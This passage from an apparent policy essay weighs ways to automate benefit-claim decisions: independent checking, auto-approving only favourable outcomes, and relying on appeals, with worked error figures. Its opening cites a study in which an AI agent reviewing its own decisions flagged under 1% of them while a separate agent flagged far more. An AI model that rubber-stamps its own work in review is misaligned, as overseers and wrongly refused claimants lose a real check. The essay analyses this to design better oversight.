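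A checking assistant should use different evidence from the recommendation system where possible, because two programs that read the same payroll record can make the same mistake. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated this kind of checking with AI agents instead of people. An agent reviewing its own decisions flagged fewer than 1% of them, while a separate agent flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy it was checking. More flags don't necessarily mean better review, but the self-review provided almost no check on the agent's decisions.

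This AI help mainly serves the checking job. It can free up time for reviewers to ask about hardship, but they still have to decide how much weight hardship deserves. Colorado bars AI help in the reviews that people request after a refusal.

### Automating only favourable outcomes

An agency can let software approve claims and send every proposed refusal to an officer. People who get what they asked for seldom need someone to hear their side, so officers can spend their time on those whose claims might be refused.

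Suppose the software proposes to refuse 20% of the 48,000 claims, and 5% of its proposed refusals and 5% of its proposed approvals are wrong. Officers would have 18.75 minutes for each of the 9,600 proposed refusals.

| Result | Quick review of every claim | Full review of proposed refusals only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals caught, of 480 | 135 | 366 |
| Wrong approvals caught, of 1,920 | 540 | 0 |
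| All errors caught | 675 | 366 |

The office catches fewer errors in total, but the number of people it wrongly refuses falls from 345 to 114. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to refuse an eligible person than to pay an ineligible one. The public bears much of the cost of wrong approvals, but they can also harm claimants. The claimant with the late wages owed €400 because the office had overpaid her in March and April, when nobody had a reason to question the payments.

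The agency also has to define "favourable" carefully, because an award that is €100 too low looks like an approval and the claimant may not notice the mistake. Software should approve a claim automatically only if the award gives the person everything they claimed or could be entitled to. Even then, officers need to use the time this saves to review the remaining cases. Cigna paid most claims automatically, but its doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

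Some laws already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of Britain's data protection rules for law enforcement, a decision is "significant" only if its effect is adverse. Britain's general rules are broader and cover solely automated decisions with any legal or similarly significant effect, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Automatic benefit awards would therefore probably still need safeguards as well as authorising legislation.

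### Open automation with an appeal

If the law allows it, an agency can let the software decide every case and have its officers hear appeals. In the invented office, if 5% of claimants appealed, officers would have 75 minutes for each appeal, which would be enough for both jobs.

The weakness is that the office relies on the people affected to find the errors. Suppose half of the software's 2,400 monthly errors harm claimants and half favour them. People are unlikely to appeal against being paid too much. The quick review of every claim would catch about 338 of the 1,200 harmful errors. Even if officers catch 90% of the errors that reach them on appeal, about 375 of the people harmed, or 31%, would have to appeal for the office to catch as many.

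Most wrongly treated claimants may not appeal. Only 6% of people sued over debts in Los Angeles respond, and Cigna expected 5% of its members to appeal a bulk refusal. If 6% of the wrongly treated claimants appealed, officers would correct about 65 errors. A high success rate among appeals wouldn't show that the system was working, because it would leave out everyone who didn't appeal.

People can fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. A claimant may be ill, may not read the agency's language well, or may assume the computer is right. Someone who needs money this week may find it easier to borrow than to wait for a hearing. Roughly three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer, according to Worledge and colleagues. A claimant with a relative who can write a good letter may do much better than one with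 a stronger case and nobody to help.

The agency can make appeals easier by taking them over the phone and continuing to pay the benefit until an officer decides. The decision letter should also state the facts the software used. "Your income was above the limit" gives the claimant with the late wages little to dispute, but "We counted €2,700 as your pay for May" lets her see the mistake. Officers could also call a random sample of people who were refused and didn't appeal, to find out how many should have.

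Each successful appeal should lead the agency to look for other people with the same problem. If an officer finds that the software counted wages paid late in the wrong month, the agency can search its records for every claimant with a similar pattern of pay and reopen those cases, including those of people who didn't know they had anything to appeal.
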